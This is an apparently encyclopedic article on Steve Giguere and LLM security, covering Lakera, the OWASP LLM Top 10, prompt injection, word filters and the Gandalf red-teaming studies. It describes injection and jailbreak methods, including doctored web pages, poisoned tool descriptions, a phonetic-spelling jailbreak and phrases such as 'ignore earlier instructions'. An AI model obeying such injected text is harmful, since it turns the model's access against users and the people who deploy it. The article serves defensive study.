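# Steve Giguere on the security of language models and AI agents

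## Steve Giguere's path from software security to AI security

Steve Giguere is a programmer who became a security advocate, someone who gives talks, writes articles and makes videos about security for an employer with a commercial interest in the subject. He worked on ordinary software for about three decades, first writing it and later helping companies protect it, before moving to AI security. He has worked since at least July 2025 for Lakera, a company that sells protection for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

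Much of the writing about AI risk comes from people who build or study models. Giguere comes from the side of the industry where companies buy finished models and connect them to their own systems. Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, told Fortune (2024) that firms usually build a customer service chatbot or research assistant on an off-the-shelf model and connect it to sensitive data. Keeping the result safe then falls largely to existing security staff. Giguere has spent years among such staff and had already seen the tools they relied on fail when companies moved to the cloud, so his opinion about which old security practices carry over to AI is worth having. But he is a practitioner with no experiments of his own on record, and Lakera sells one of the remedies he recommends.

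### From embedded code to the cloud

Giguere told his history most fully in July 2023, in The Application Security Podcast's episode *Steve Giguere -- Cloud AppSec*. At sixteen, in the 1980s, he used flaws in his school's UNIX system to give himself the teacher's privileges and changed everyone's password to "peaches". The school threw him out for a time because of it. After his father protested, Giguere went to an adult high school that happened to teach the programming language C.

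Giguere says security was hardly a career in the 1990s, so he spent the decade writing code, much of it for embedded systems (computers built into other machines), and moved from C to C++ to Java. He worked in aerospace, then telecoms, then the car industry. Aerospace got him interested in quality because planes can crash when their software fails.

That interest led him to Coverity in its early days. Coverity made a static analysis tool, a program that reads source code without running it and reports likely faults. The much larger Synopsys bought Coverity, and there Giguere encountered nearly everything then considered application security (AppSec), the practice of finding and preventing flaws in software across its design, code, delivery and operation. His new colleagues included fuzzing specialists from Codenomicon who had found Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in encryption software used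 by much of the web. Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. According to Arrested DevOps' *The Reality of DevSecOps With Steve Giguere* (2021), his own work at Synopsys was to establish DevSecOps at large companies. DevSecOps means building security checks into the process by which developers write, deliver and run software.

Around 2017, Giguere's customers were moving to containers, sealed packages that hold a program together with what it needs to run, and to Kubernetes, the system that manages containers in bulk. In that setting, he told the podcast, "nothing we did worked". A scanner would check one small piece of code and miss weaknesses in how the pieces communicated, in the container, or in the settings of the cloud underneath. He went to work for two container security firms, Aqua Security and StackRox, as a solution architect, an engineer who fits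 a product to a customer's systems. He then joined Bridgecrew, a startup that checked cloud configurations, which Palo Alto Networks acquired. By October 2021 he was a developer advocate there, and later he spoke for Prisma Cloud, Palo Alto's cloud security product. He also wrote rules for Checkov, a free scanner for the files companies use to set up their cloud systems.

Alongside these jobs he ran a personal blog and podcast, *Codifyre*, and a second podcast, *CoSeCast*, and co-organised a London meet-up on DevSecOps. His book recommendation in the 2023 interview foreshadows his later work. He chose an old handbook for attackers of web applications because he would rather someone showed him how to break things than lectured him on secure coding.

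### What an attack on a language model looks like

The field he moved to next has its own vocabulary, and his claims make little sense without it.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and continues or answers whatever text it receives. For example, someone can ask for a three-line summary of a contract and paste the contract below the request. Most LLM security problems arise because the model receives the request and the contract as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates the instructions from the material.

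Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and list secret discount codes. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in something the model will later read for somebody else. Giguere demonstrates this in a video that Check Point, the security company that now owns Lakera, posted on its user forum. The attacker publishes a doctored travel page. An AI travel planner reads the page while preparing a trip and copies a fraudulent "cheap tickets" link into the traveller's itinerary. The traveller types nothing unusual and never sees the attack. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), by a specialist in browser security, calls the hijacked program a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that uses its real authority for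 the wrong person.

The amount of harm depends on what the model can do. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, payments or databases. Lakera's *Gandalf*, an announcement of a hacking game, describes a legal assistant that looks up court documents and emails summaries to clients. A forged filing could get it to send out the name of a protected witness. Memory makes this worse. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Assistants and Agents* points out that many agents keep notes between conversations, so malicious text that gets in once can affect later sessions.

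A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects what goes in or comes out and can block it. For the travel planner, that might be a filter that removes links to unknown sites before the traveller sees the itinerary. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. Giguere does this on a small scale in the travel video, where he tries a blunt command, then an emotional plea, then something written like advertising copy, and a few changes of wording turn a failed attempt into a full score.

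### When he turned to AI

Giguere moved into AI security later than his present title might suggest. In the July 2023 interview, some eight months after the release of ChatGPT, he was a cloud security advocate and argued that cloud security belongs inside application security. A year later, OWASP's *Stephen Giguere* (2024), a speaker profile for a conference in Lisbon, still listed him as a developer advocate at Palo Alto Networks. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance.) The conference schedule from OWASP (2024) lists his talk on 27 June about GitHub Actions, a service that builds and releases software automatically. Other people gave the talks on AI that day, one about malicious packages spread through AI hallucinations and another about whether application security was ready for generative AI.

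Giguere dates his interest earlier. In *From Alexa Mishearing You to AI Agents Acting on It*, Giguere (2025) recalls writing about voice assistants in 2019 and warning that their misunderstandings would go from amusing to dangerous as they gained abilities. He doesn't give the title of that piece or say where it appeared, so the date can't be checked from his account, though it may well be right. He made AI his job later, between the middle of 2024 and July 2025 according to the dated evidence.

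The earliest dated publication on language models that carries Giguere's name is a passage of about two pages in *Cloud Native Application Protection Platforms*, a guide by Miles, Giguere and Smith that O'Reilly published in September 2024. The book is about a type of product that puts many cloud security tools on one platform. O'Reilly produced it in collaboration with Palo Alto Networks, which sells such a platform and where both Giguere and Taylor Smith worked. The passage, headed "Isn't an LLM Also Data?", is near the end of the eighth chapter, which covers tools that find sensitive data across a company's cloud accounts and check who can reach it. It divides an AI application into three parts and lists what can go wrong in each.

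| Part of the application | What belongs to it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Software libraries, prompt templates, models, source data | Corrupt packages, insecure templates, flaws in the model, data of unclear origin |
| Application stack | Cloud AI services, infrastructure, databases | Poor visibility of AI use, no way to rank risks, services exposed by accident, misconfigured data stores |
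| Runtime | Every exchange between application and model | Guardrail bypass and prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data to the model, denial of service, malicious output, extraction of data from the model |

Miles and colleagues recommend AI security posture management, meaning tools that discover which models a company runs, map the data flowing through them and alert the company when something looks wrong. They want these tools integrated with the firewall and the cloud platform. It is a sensible checklist that treats the language model as one more asset in the cloud team's inventory. Prompt injection gets half a line. A few pages earlier, they mention it as a way to extract sensitive data, and warn against accidentally training a model on production data, but they never explain how an injection works or why it is hard to stop. The passage doesn't mention agents or criticize word filters.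 The book has three authors, so the passage is weak evidence of what Giguere in particular thought in 2024. If it does reflect his view, he developed the positions he is now known for later.

AbeBooks' *Stephen Giguere* describes him as "Chief AI Advocate at Stealth AI", on a mission to simplify the integration of AI into application security, and as co-host of a YouTube channel, *wired_in*. "Stealth" is startup slang for a company that has not yet announced itself, so the name may be a placeholder. Sessionize's *Steve Giguere*, a speaker profile in his own words, gives the same title with no employer and places him in Toronto. Both profiles are undated, but neither mentions Lakera, and the AbeBooks text already lists the book among his works, so he most likely held the job in the months between Palo Alto and Lakera.

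### Lakera and what it sells

Lakera's *AI Security Is Application Security* (2025) announces an evening event for 25 people at the company's San Francisco office on 30 July 2025, and lists Giguere, Lakera's Principal AI Security Advocate, as the speaker. The announcement's title is the first claim this reference examines.

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021, and it has offices in Zurich and San Francisco. *Lakera* (Watts, 2025), a talk by one of the company's product managers, describes its business as "runtime security for agents at scale". Lakera Guard, the main product, is a guardrail service that operates at runtime, while a program is in use. It screens what goes into a customer's AI application, tries to catch prompt injections, and controls how agents use their tools and data. With Lakera Red, the company red-teams a customer's system before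 launch to find its weak points.

Check Point (2025) says Lakera's platform detects more than 98 percent of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 0.5 percent and a delay of under 50 milliseconds. These are marketing figures from a press release that doesn't describe the test behind them. Detection rates depend heavily on the test, because an attacker who can rephrase and try again is harder to stop than a fixed list of known attacks. Even within the stated false alarm rate, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day could block nearly 5,000 of them.

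Practitioners who don't sell guardrails can rank the remedies differently. In the August 2026 SE Radio interview *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents*, Corbridge puts least privilege first, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. He puts sandboxing second, which means running the agent where it can do little damage, and guardrails third, as a useful but imperfect layer. Corbridge has his own project to mention, an open-source tool called Adrian. His ranking suggests that a buyer should settle an agent's permissions before shopping for a filter, though it doesn't make Guard a bad product.

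Giguere's job is to promote Lakera as well as AI security, and the two are not always easy to separate. The agenda for his July talk ends with a look at Guard in use. In the August article, he credits Guard with making text-only systems "relatively easy in practice to sandbox" but offers no evidence. His praise of Guard is advertising, but his reasoning about filters and agents can still be sound, and readers can check it against work by people Lakera does not pay.

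On 16 September 2025, soon after Giguere appears on record at Lakera, Check Point announced an agreement to buy the company and expected to close the deal in the fourth quarter. The price was $300 million, according to Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*. Check Point has since completed the purchase, according to *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*. The deal probably closed in the fourth quarter, because Lakera's *The Year of the Agent* (2025), the notice for a webinar on 10 December, already lists Rojas-Carulla with a post at Check Point. The same notice lists Giguere under his old title. Check Point now calls Lakera's two main products AI Agent Security and AI Red Teaming.

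### How much of his AI work is on record

Giguere's job is to speak in public, but there are only two articles by him. One, from August 2025, is an opinion piece that takes about five minutes to read and is the only article on his author page at Lakera. The other, *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, is about 1,300 words long and supports a scoring system for flaws in AI agents. The blog catalogue Plushcap names Giguere as the article's author. The July talk survives as an unsigned outline in Lakera's wording, which may or may not be his.

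Giguere presents *Breaking Point*, a video series of at least six episodes in which he plays through challenges from Lakera's hacking game. An administrator, _Val_, posted the first episode in *Lakera Videos* on Check Point's forum. According to _Val_, in the third episode Giguere breaks each challenge into the attacker's objective, the vector by which the attack arrives, and a scenario that makes it possible. The sixth concerns a desktop chatbot that relies on tools from outside suppliers. The attack is placed in the written description of a tool, which the chatbot reads to learn what the tool does. The blurb that _Val_ posted for this episode is in the first person, presumably Giguere's, and advises against trusting metadata. Because Lakera designed these applications to be breakable, the demonstrations show very well how an attack works but not how often one succeeds against a system in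 real use.

His latest dated appearance is the 45-minute webinar in December 2025, which he shared with six other speakers. The remaining record is a credit in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, where Huang lists "Steve Giguere, Lakera" among more than a hundred contributors to the scoring system, alongside Haber and Watts. Huang does not specify what Giguere contributed.

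## Is AI security a form of application security?

Lakera scheduled Giguere's talk "AI Security Is Application Security" as a webinar on 29 July 2025, a day before the evening event in San Francisco. Both event pages have the same five-point agenda, and neither has a recording or transcript. The agenda starts with common misconceptions, then covers the risks of generative AI and good practice, "from prompt red teaming to architecting for agentic systems". None of the five points gives a reason for the claim in the title. In its blurb, Lakera even suggests the opposite by warning security leaders about "a new class of threats".

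Giguere had made the argument about the cloud two years earlier. In the July 2023 interview, the hosts of The Application Security Podcast asked what sentence he would put on a billboard at a big security conference, and he answered, "Everything is application security."

### The argument of 2023

Synopsys built its application security business by buying a static analysis product first, and Giguere doubted that anyone starting afresh for the cloud would do the same. He would first secure the pipeline, the automated system that carries code from a developer to the running product, because attackers had recently been tampering with software as it passed through. Next he would secure the cloud environment where the code runs, including its servers, networks and permissions, which a modern team describes in files much like program code.

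Dependencies add further to the work of securing an application. A build script on GitHub may call a ready-made action, which calls other actions and runs in a container built by a stranger. Giguere asked where the application ends and described the problem as "turtles all the way down". He wanted teams to check the whole chain.

He also argued that a flaw matters if an attacker can reach it. Suppose a scanner reports that a line of code is open to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. The team can't tell from the report whether anyone outside could reach that line. If the cloud set-up is also written as code, they can trace the route before anything goes live. They are then using knowledge of the infrastructure to answer a question about the application, which is why Giguere considered this "still application security". He said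 in the interview that most static analysis tools "suck" because they pile up findings without this kind of context.

Large companies tend to divide this work among teams that barely know each other. Giguere recalled asking for people from DevOps, application security and cloud security to join a meeting. When they shook hands, he wondered whether they were meeting for the first time. A company organised this way can easily miss a flaw that depends on both the code and the cloud settings. He said start-ups were more likely to treat the work as one job.

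This is a persuasive argument about who should look after what. The slogan is weaker because it is too broad to rule anything out. It also suited Giguere's employer, Palo Alto Networks, which was then turning his division into its application security division.

### From the cloud to language models

The same reasoning extends to AI in a few steps, only some of which Giguere has published. His premise, from 2023, is that an application includes whatever it depends on. The next step is to count the model and its prompts, data and tools among those dependencies. His 2024 guide with Miles and Smith comes close to this, because it puts models and prompt templates in the supply chain beside ordinary software libraries.

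The next two points are inferences that the talk's outline doesn't include, though Giguere may well have made both in the talk. If reachability decides how much a flaw matters, a chatbot that obeys a stranger is a far more serious problem when it can open the customer database than when it can only print text on that stranger's screen. If separate teams miss problems that fall between their areas, a company that gives responsibility for AI to a new group with no ties to its security staff will repeat the mistake it made with the cloud.

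The title can mean that the people who secure applications should also take charge of securing AI, or that their methods will work on it. A company could be right to accept the first claim and badly wrong to accept the second.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP's ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models is a reasonable place to test Giguere's claim about methods. Steve Wilson, who leads the list, describes its origin in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In the spring of 2023, while summarising research with ChatGPT, he showed it a few entries from OWASP's older list for web applications and asked for a draft about language models in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP. Some of the resemblance between AI risks and application risks therefore comes from the template, which biases the test slightly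 in Giguere's favour.

A volunteer group then took over. By the mid-2023 release candidate, it had more than 440 members and 125 active contributors, and a team of at least 12 experts had examined each entry (OWASP, 2023). Version 1.0 followed in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*.

For the August 2026 edition, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against a record of real failures for the first time. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and incidents from public vulnerability databases count for the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

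| 2026 rank and entry | 2025 rank | 2023 rank (release candidate) | Nearest item in Giguere's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Prompt injection |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | Data leakage |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | Agent tool misuse |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | 5 | Supply chain issues |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3, as training data poisoning | None |
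| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4, as model denial of service | None |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | 9, as overreliance | None |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Absent | None |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Absent | None |
| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | 2, as insecure output handling | None |

The 2025 edition dropped the separate entries for insecure plugins and model theft and added system prompt leakage and vector weaknesses. The 2026 edition kept the same ten subjects but changed the rank of eight. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same 2026 order as Invicti. In its announcement, OWASP (2026) confirms that excessive agency rose to third place, quoting Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project. Bargury says the experts and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

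The four specific risks in Giguere's outline match the top four entries on OWASP's 2026 list, which was published a year later. Three of the four already led the 2025 list, which makes the match less impressive. Tool misuse is also only a loose match for excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs and can lead to misuse. The outline also mentions "model misuse", which is too vague to match to an entry.

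### What existing practice covers

Improper output handling is the easiest entry for an experienced web developer to understand. If a chatbot's answer contains JavaScript and the page runs it, whoever steered the answer can run code in the reader's browser. OWASP's 2023 list recommends treating the model like any other user, validating what it sends to other programs and encoding what it sends to the screen. Developers have long done the same with comments typed by strangers. Supply chain risk raises the same questions about origin and tampering for a downloaded model as for a downloaded library, and Giguere was asking those questions in 2023.

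The remedy for excessive agency is least privilege, which security staff were applying long before chatbots existed. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a tool that summarises email, which only needs to read messages. If it can also send them, an attacker who gets an instruction into the inbox can send mail too, and can do so in anyone's name if the tool doesn't run with the permissions of the person using it. The developer should remove the sending function, run the tool with that person's permissions, and make it ask for confirmation before doing anything important.

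Two more entries need only some adjustment. For hidden context exposure, OWASP advises developers to assume that users can extract an application's concealed instructions and to keep secrets out of them, which follows the old rule against relying on obscurity. Unbounded consumption means an attacker can run up a huge bill or slow the service down. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because one request can set off a long chain of reasoning or a whole group of agents. Developers also have to cap spending and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

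Familiar application security controls address only part of the risk of sensitive information disclosure. Access rules can stop a model from opening files that its user may not see, but a model that has legitimately read a secret can still reveal it in a paraphrase. According to Citadelo, OWASP now judges severity by what the recipient could learn, even if the text looks harmless. Familiar controls also only partly address vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical indexes that applications use to find relevant documents. Permissions can control who searches an index, but they don't stop someone from reconstructing the text from the numbers.

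Data and model poisoning is harder. A team can check where its training data came from, but once a model has learned from corrupted data there is no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

Misinformation may not involve an attacker. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap for any item. Invicti's explanation is that teams are still thinking of older uses, in which a wrong answer stayed in the chat window. Security people may also undervalue failures that don't need an adversary, because they spend their careers thinking about adversaries. If so, that is a drawback of treating AI security as a form of application security.

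Prompt injection has the opposite pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would fall out of the top ten if risks were ranked by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that the risk is overrated. Public databases may also miss many attacks on companies' private chatbots. The better reason to keep prompt injection at the top is technical.

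### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. The program takes whatever the visitor types and pastes it into a command for the database:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ada'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The command now ends with `customer = '' OR '1'='1'`. One always equals one, so the condition holds for every row and the database returns everybody's orders.

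A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE customer = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command without the name, then treats the name only as a value. If an attacker enters a command as the name, the database just searches for a customer with that name. This works for any text an attacker could type, so nobody has to predict the next attack.

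A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve the application. The model only predicts the next token from the combined text. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give such passages less weight, but neither measure guarantees the separation that the database enforces.

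David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote this in December 2025 because he kept meeting web security specialists who assumed that the two attacks were alike. He thinks the comparison is dangerous because people who expect a complete fix may build a system that is safe only if one exists. They are also the people most likely to find Giguere's title reassuring, though nothing in the outline suggests that Giguere makes this mistake.

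His alternative, however, is close to the argument of 2023. David C wants developers to assume that an attacker can control the model, and to limit what the system can do with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He likes a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give the stranger. The drawback is that the assistant can't pay a supplier's emailed invoice by itself. David C says a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is too high.

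So the flaw at the top of the list has no fix like the one application security found for SQL injection, but application security offers the best ways to limit the damage. OWASP's 2026 guide gives similar advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

### A colleague's objection

*The Security Company of the Future Will Look Like OpenAI* (Rojas-Carulla, 2025), published two months before Giguere's talk, appears to contradict the talk directly. Rojas-Carulla, Lakera's chief scientist, calls AI security "a whole new game". He argues that traditional security protects systems that people can analyse and predict, and so can secure with rules. A model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that even its makers struggle to understand, and any text it reads can change what it does, which he summarises as "data is code". He compares using traditional tools on such a system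 to using a spell-checker to understand a picture. Attackers also need less skill, since 11-year-olds have talked their way past all the defences in Lakera's game Gandalf.

His point about data and code is right, and it also distinguishes prompt injection from SQL injection. His account of traditional security is less fair. He writes that its rules are known and its attack surfaces fixed, which is a poor description of the cloud systems that Giguere's tools couldn't handle around 2017. He also offers no measurements, and his essay ends by predicting success for a security company with AI at its core, which is how Lakera presents itself. Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, likewise calls securing AI "an AI-first problem" on the company's website, so Giguere's title departs from the company's position.

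Giguere and Rojas-Carulla disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think the old tools fail, and both cite the cloud as the precedent. Rojas-Carulla recalls that established vendors were unprepared for the cloud, and concludes that the winners in AI security will build from scratch. Giguere thinks security teams should broaden their idea of an application, which he recalls was too narrow for the cloud. His agenda also ends with Lakera Guard, the kind of purpose-built product Rojas-Carulla calls for.

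The two views could still lead a company to spend its money differently. A company that follows Rojas-Carulla will look first for AI that can recognise an attack, while one that follows the logic of Giguere's 2023 argument will first find out what its model can reach and reduce that access. The second is the better place to start, because it limits the damage from attacks that no detector recognises. But restricting access doesn't show whether the model is under attack, and for that the company needs people who understand how models fail.

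## Why word filters fail against prompt injection, and what red-teaming adds

The simplest way to detect an attack on a language model is to look for words attackers tend to use. A developer lists forbidden phrases or writes a regular expression (regex), a pattern that matches many similar phrases, and the application refuses any message that contains a match. Giguere criticizes this method in his August 2025 article, in a passage that begins "Here's where I get grumpy".

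Giguere writes that a lot of AI security still consists of static lists of bad words and patterns, an old technique that worked for web forms. He names no product and cites no survey to support this. Someone in his job sees many security products, but his employer also benefits if buyers think its competitors are primitive, so the claim needs more support than he gives it.

His point about language is much stronger. Suppose a developer tries to stop a chatbot from revealing a password by blocking every message that contains the word "password". A user can ask for the "pw" instead. The developer adds "pw" to the list, and the user asks in German, or asks for a rhyme. Each new entry blocks only one more wording. A web form is easier to protect because it can reject anything but a specific kind of input, such as a date, while a chatbot has to accept ordinary language.

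Giguere concludes that a word filter can't block a meaning, and compares using one to stopping a chainsaw with an oven mitt. He is right if the aim is to block every attack. A word filter may still stop some attacks, but he has no figures on how many.

### The Pronunciation Bypass

His main example comes from 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward researchers who find flaws in AI models. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Pronunciation Bypass" Tactic*, published two weeks before his article, credits the discovery to Mike Takahashi. The attacker writes a forbidden subject in stylised spelling, tells the model to interpret the text by how it sounds, and asks for details. The model identifies the subject and answers a question it would normally refuse. 0DIN lists 11 affected models from seven developers, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and rates the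 severity as low.

Giguere presents this as a way around keyword filters. A keyword filter would probably miss the odd spelling, but 0DIN tested the models' own refusals, which come largely from training and don't depend on a list of words. The models understood the request well enough to answer it but didn't refuse. So the example is weak evidence against keyword filters, and it counts somewhat against the remedy Giguere puts first.

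### Two of his remedies

That remedy is "semantic guardrails", which Lakera sells and which he describes as filters that understand intent. Typically a second model checks the message, and often the reply, for signs of an attack. It can recognise wordings that nobody put on a list, because it has learned from examples or follows a description of what to look for. But it is slower and more expensive than a regex, and it can make mistakes of its own.

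Giguere also proposes "phonetic risk fuzzing" for assistants that take spoken commands. He had worked alongside fuzzing specialists at Synopsys, and the proposal applies their method to sound. A tester would play the speech recogniser many versions of a command, with different accents, background noise and words that sound alike. Wherever the transcript differed from what the speaker said, the tester would check whether the mistake would trigger a different action. Giguere wants an AI trained on adversarial pronunciations to generate the test cases, since a person could try only a few. He gives the idea one sentence and reports no trial of it. The test is sensible, but it only finds weak spots, and someone still has to decide what the assistant should do when it mishears.

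### The game with the password

Lakera has much better evidence on filters than Giguere's article contains. It comes from Gandalf, a game in which players write prompts to get a language model to reveal a secret password. Players who succeed move on to a level with stronger defences.

The game Gandalf began at a company hackathon in April 2023, according to Lakera's *Gandalf New UI and Enhanced AI Security Education*. One team built defences for a model with a secret, and another team attacked them (Lakera, *Who Is Gandalf*). The game went online that May, when Giguere was still at Palo Alto. The podcaster Guy Podjarny has interviewed two men as its creator, David Haber in The Secure Developer's *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber* and Mateo Rojas-Carulla in Tessl's *Navigating AI Security with Gandalf's Creator* (2025). Lakera says Václav Volhejn designed the first version.

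More than a million people have played the game. For about five weeks in late 2024, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues used it to run a randomised experiment, described in *Gandalf the Red* (2025). They gave each player one of three OpenAI models, and gave the model one of three jobs: open-ended chat, summarising text, or talking only about wizards. Every player started with an undefended model, then faced one with a short instruction to protect the password or stick to its job. The next three levels came in random order, each adding one defence, and the last level combined defences. More than 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts.

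The players' attacks support what Giguere says about language. Players wrote in other languages, invented emergencies, and asked for the password in code. In open-ended chat, some of the most successful attacks asked for a hint, referred to the password indirectly, or requested a poem about the forbidden word. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, probably the first phrase anyone would put on a blocklist, worked much better against the summariser, where the attacker first had to get the model to treat the text as an instruction.

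### What a word filter stops, and whom it annoys

Pfister and colleagues wanted to measure the damage that defences do to ordinary users as well as to attackers. Their Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC) treats the two groups separately. It also looks at whole sessions, because an attacker who fails can learn from the reply and try again. Security is the share of attackers who never succeed. Utility is the share of legitimate sessions that no defence interrupts. A developer combines the two:

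Score = (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much usability matters. Refusing every message gives perfect security but no utility, so this scores best only when λ is at or near 0.

Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so the researchers needed legitimate requests from elsewhere. They took 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts from a public collection and wrote 60 borderline ones designed to set off false alarms, such as a request for tips on protecting a password.

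In open-ended chat, the word filter blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", and any reply containing the password itself. A player could get past the reply check by asking for the password backwards. The table compares this filter with a second model that judged the exchange, and with a long set of instructions warning the model about common tricks. The ranges cover the three OpenAI models.

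| Defence | Attackers stopped in open chat | Attackers stopped when summarising | Attackers stopped in wizard chat | Borderline requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 43–66% | 55–64% | 41–48% | 24–28% |
| Second model as judge | 15–56% | 43–88% | 34–75% | 2–14% |
| Long instructions | 82–93% | 80–99% | 58–91% | 4–20% |

In open chat, the crude word filter stopped more attackers than the judge with all three models. In the two narrower jobs, the judge did better with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, and the word filter did better with the older GPT-3.5. The judge was always the same model it was guarding, so an attack that worked on one would often work on the other. Pfister and colleagues also put less work into the judge than into the long instructions, and they warn against generalising about which type of defence is best. All three models are now old, and a current one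 would probably judge better. Even so, Giguere's oven mitt stopped about half the attackers in a game where they could keep trying.

The word filter's bigger problem was false alarms. It wrongly refused about a quarter of the borderline requests, though that figure is rough because there were only 60, and between 2 and 9 percent of ordinary prompts, depending on the model. A help desk that answers questions about passwords all day couldn't use this filter.

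With long instructions, GPT-4's answers to ordinary users were about 15 percent shorter at the median than with no defence. Nothing had been blocked, so a developer who counts only refusals would miss the change.

### Layers and lockouts

The defences caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues ran a set of players' final prompts through all three, only 14.5 percent triggered every one. Refusing a message when any of the three flagged it stopped 87 percent of these attacks, but also 38 percent of the borderline requests. Refusing a message only when all three flagged it inconvenienced almost nobody, but let most of the attacks through.

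The best rule was usually somewhere in between. When usability was weighted three times as heavily as security, the best rule let through messages that only the word filter had flagged. A word filter can therefore be useful as one of several checks, even where it is too crude to use alone. In 2023, Haber told The Secure Developer that some familiar attacks are easy to filter out and that everyone should do so. He said the familiar attacks reach a newly deployed system within minutes.

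Combining the three defences made the last level very hard. Between 3 and 6 percent of the players who had beaten all three separately also beat it. Many players whose winning prompt got past every defence had set off alarms with earlier attempts. The researchers found that locking players out after the third alarm would have stopped 75 percent of these attackers.

The risk of locking out legitimate users depends on what they ask. Pfister and colleagues assume that each legitimate request has an independent chance of a false alarm. On that assumption, and with the combined defence's error rates for GPT-4, a limit of three alarms would lock out fewer than one in a thousand people who send ten ordinary requests, but about half of those who send ten borderline ones. An attacker who is locked out may also be able to open a new account, which the experiment didn't test.

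These results support Giguere's view that a word filter is a poor main defence. They give less support to replacing it with a filter that judges intent, since the gains came from combining defences and watching the whole session. The results also come from people trying to extract one password, and the researchers say other applications need their own tests.

### From passwords to agents

For Lakera's next large study, *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They built ten imaginary agents and froze each one at the moment when hostile text reaches its model. For example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules in which an attacker has planted an instruction to add a malicious package. The researchers can then swap in different models and score how far each one does what the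 attacker wanted, without running the whole agent.

They recruited 947 players for an agent version of Gandalf and collected 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. They kept the 210 strongest and tried them on 34 models, repeating each test five times. Models generally resisted better when they reasoned before answering, except for two very small ones that got worse. Without reasoning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. A company that pays for a larger model for better security may therefore be wasting its money, at least judging by the models available in late 2025.

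Bazinska and colleagues left out external defences, so the study doesn't show whether a product like Lakera Guard works. They also didn't measure how useful the models were for their normal tasks, so a model could score well partly by being unhelpful.

### Red-teaming

Giguere has written little about red-teaming as a method, but it suits his taste for books that show how things break. In 2023 he recommended another of these to The Application Security Podcast, *Hacking Kubernetes*, which two friends of his wrote and which works through concrete cases. Players of Gandalf learn in much the same way. According to CS50's *Ready Player 50* (2023), Harvard's introductory computer science course ran its own version of the game over four days in 2023, with a secretive duck in place of the wizard.

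The outline of Giguere's July 2025 talk includes "prompt red teaming". For a chatbot, this would mean trying hostile prompts before release, changing the prompts that fail, and fixing the weaknesses that let others through. In his article on severity scores, Giguere writes that Lakera sees the same kinds of agent failure in its red-team work and in the defences it runs for customers.

Haber told Podjarny that players' attacks fall into clear patterns, but with almost as many variations as there are attacks. Lakera therefore collects examples from the game, from red teams and from applications in use, and looks for what they have in common so that its detector can recognise new variations. Volhejn moved on to improving the detector. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023) pointed out that a notice in the game told players Lakera might use their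 anonymised input in its work on AI safety. A talk description on Meetup calls Gandalf "the world's largest AI red team" and connects it with the change of direction that led to Lakera's acquisition.

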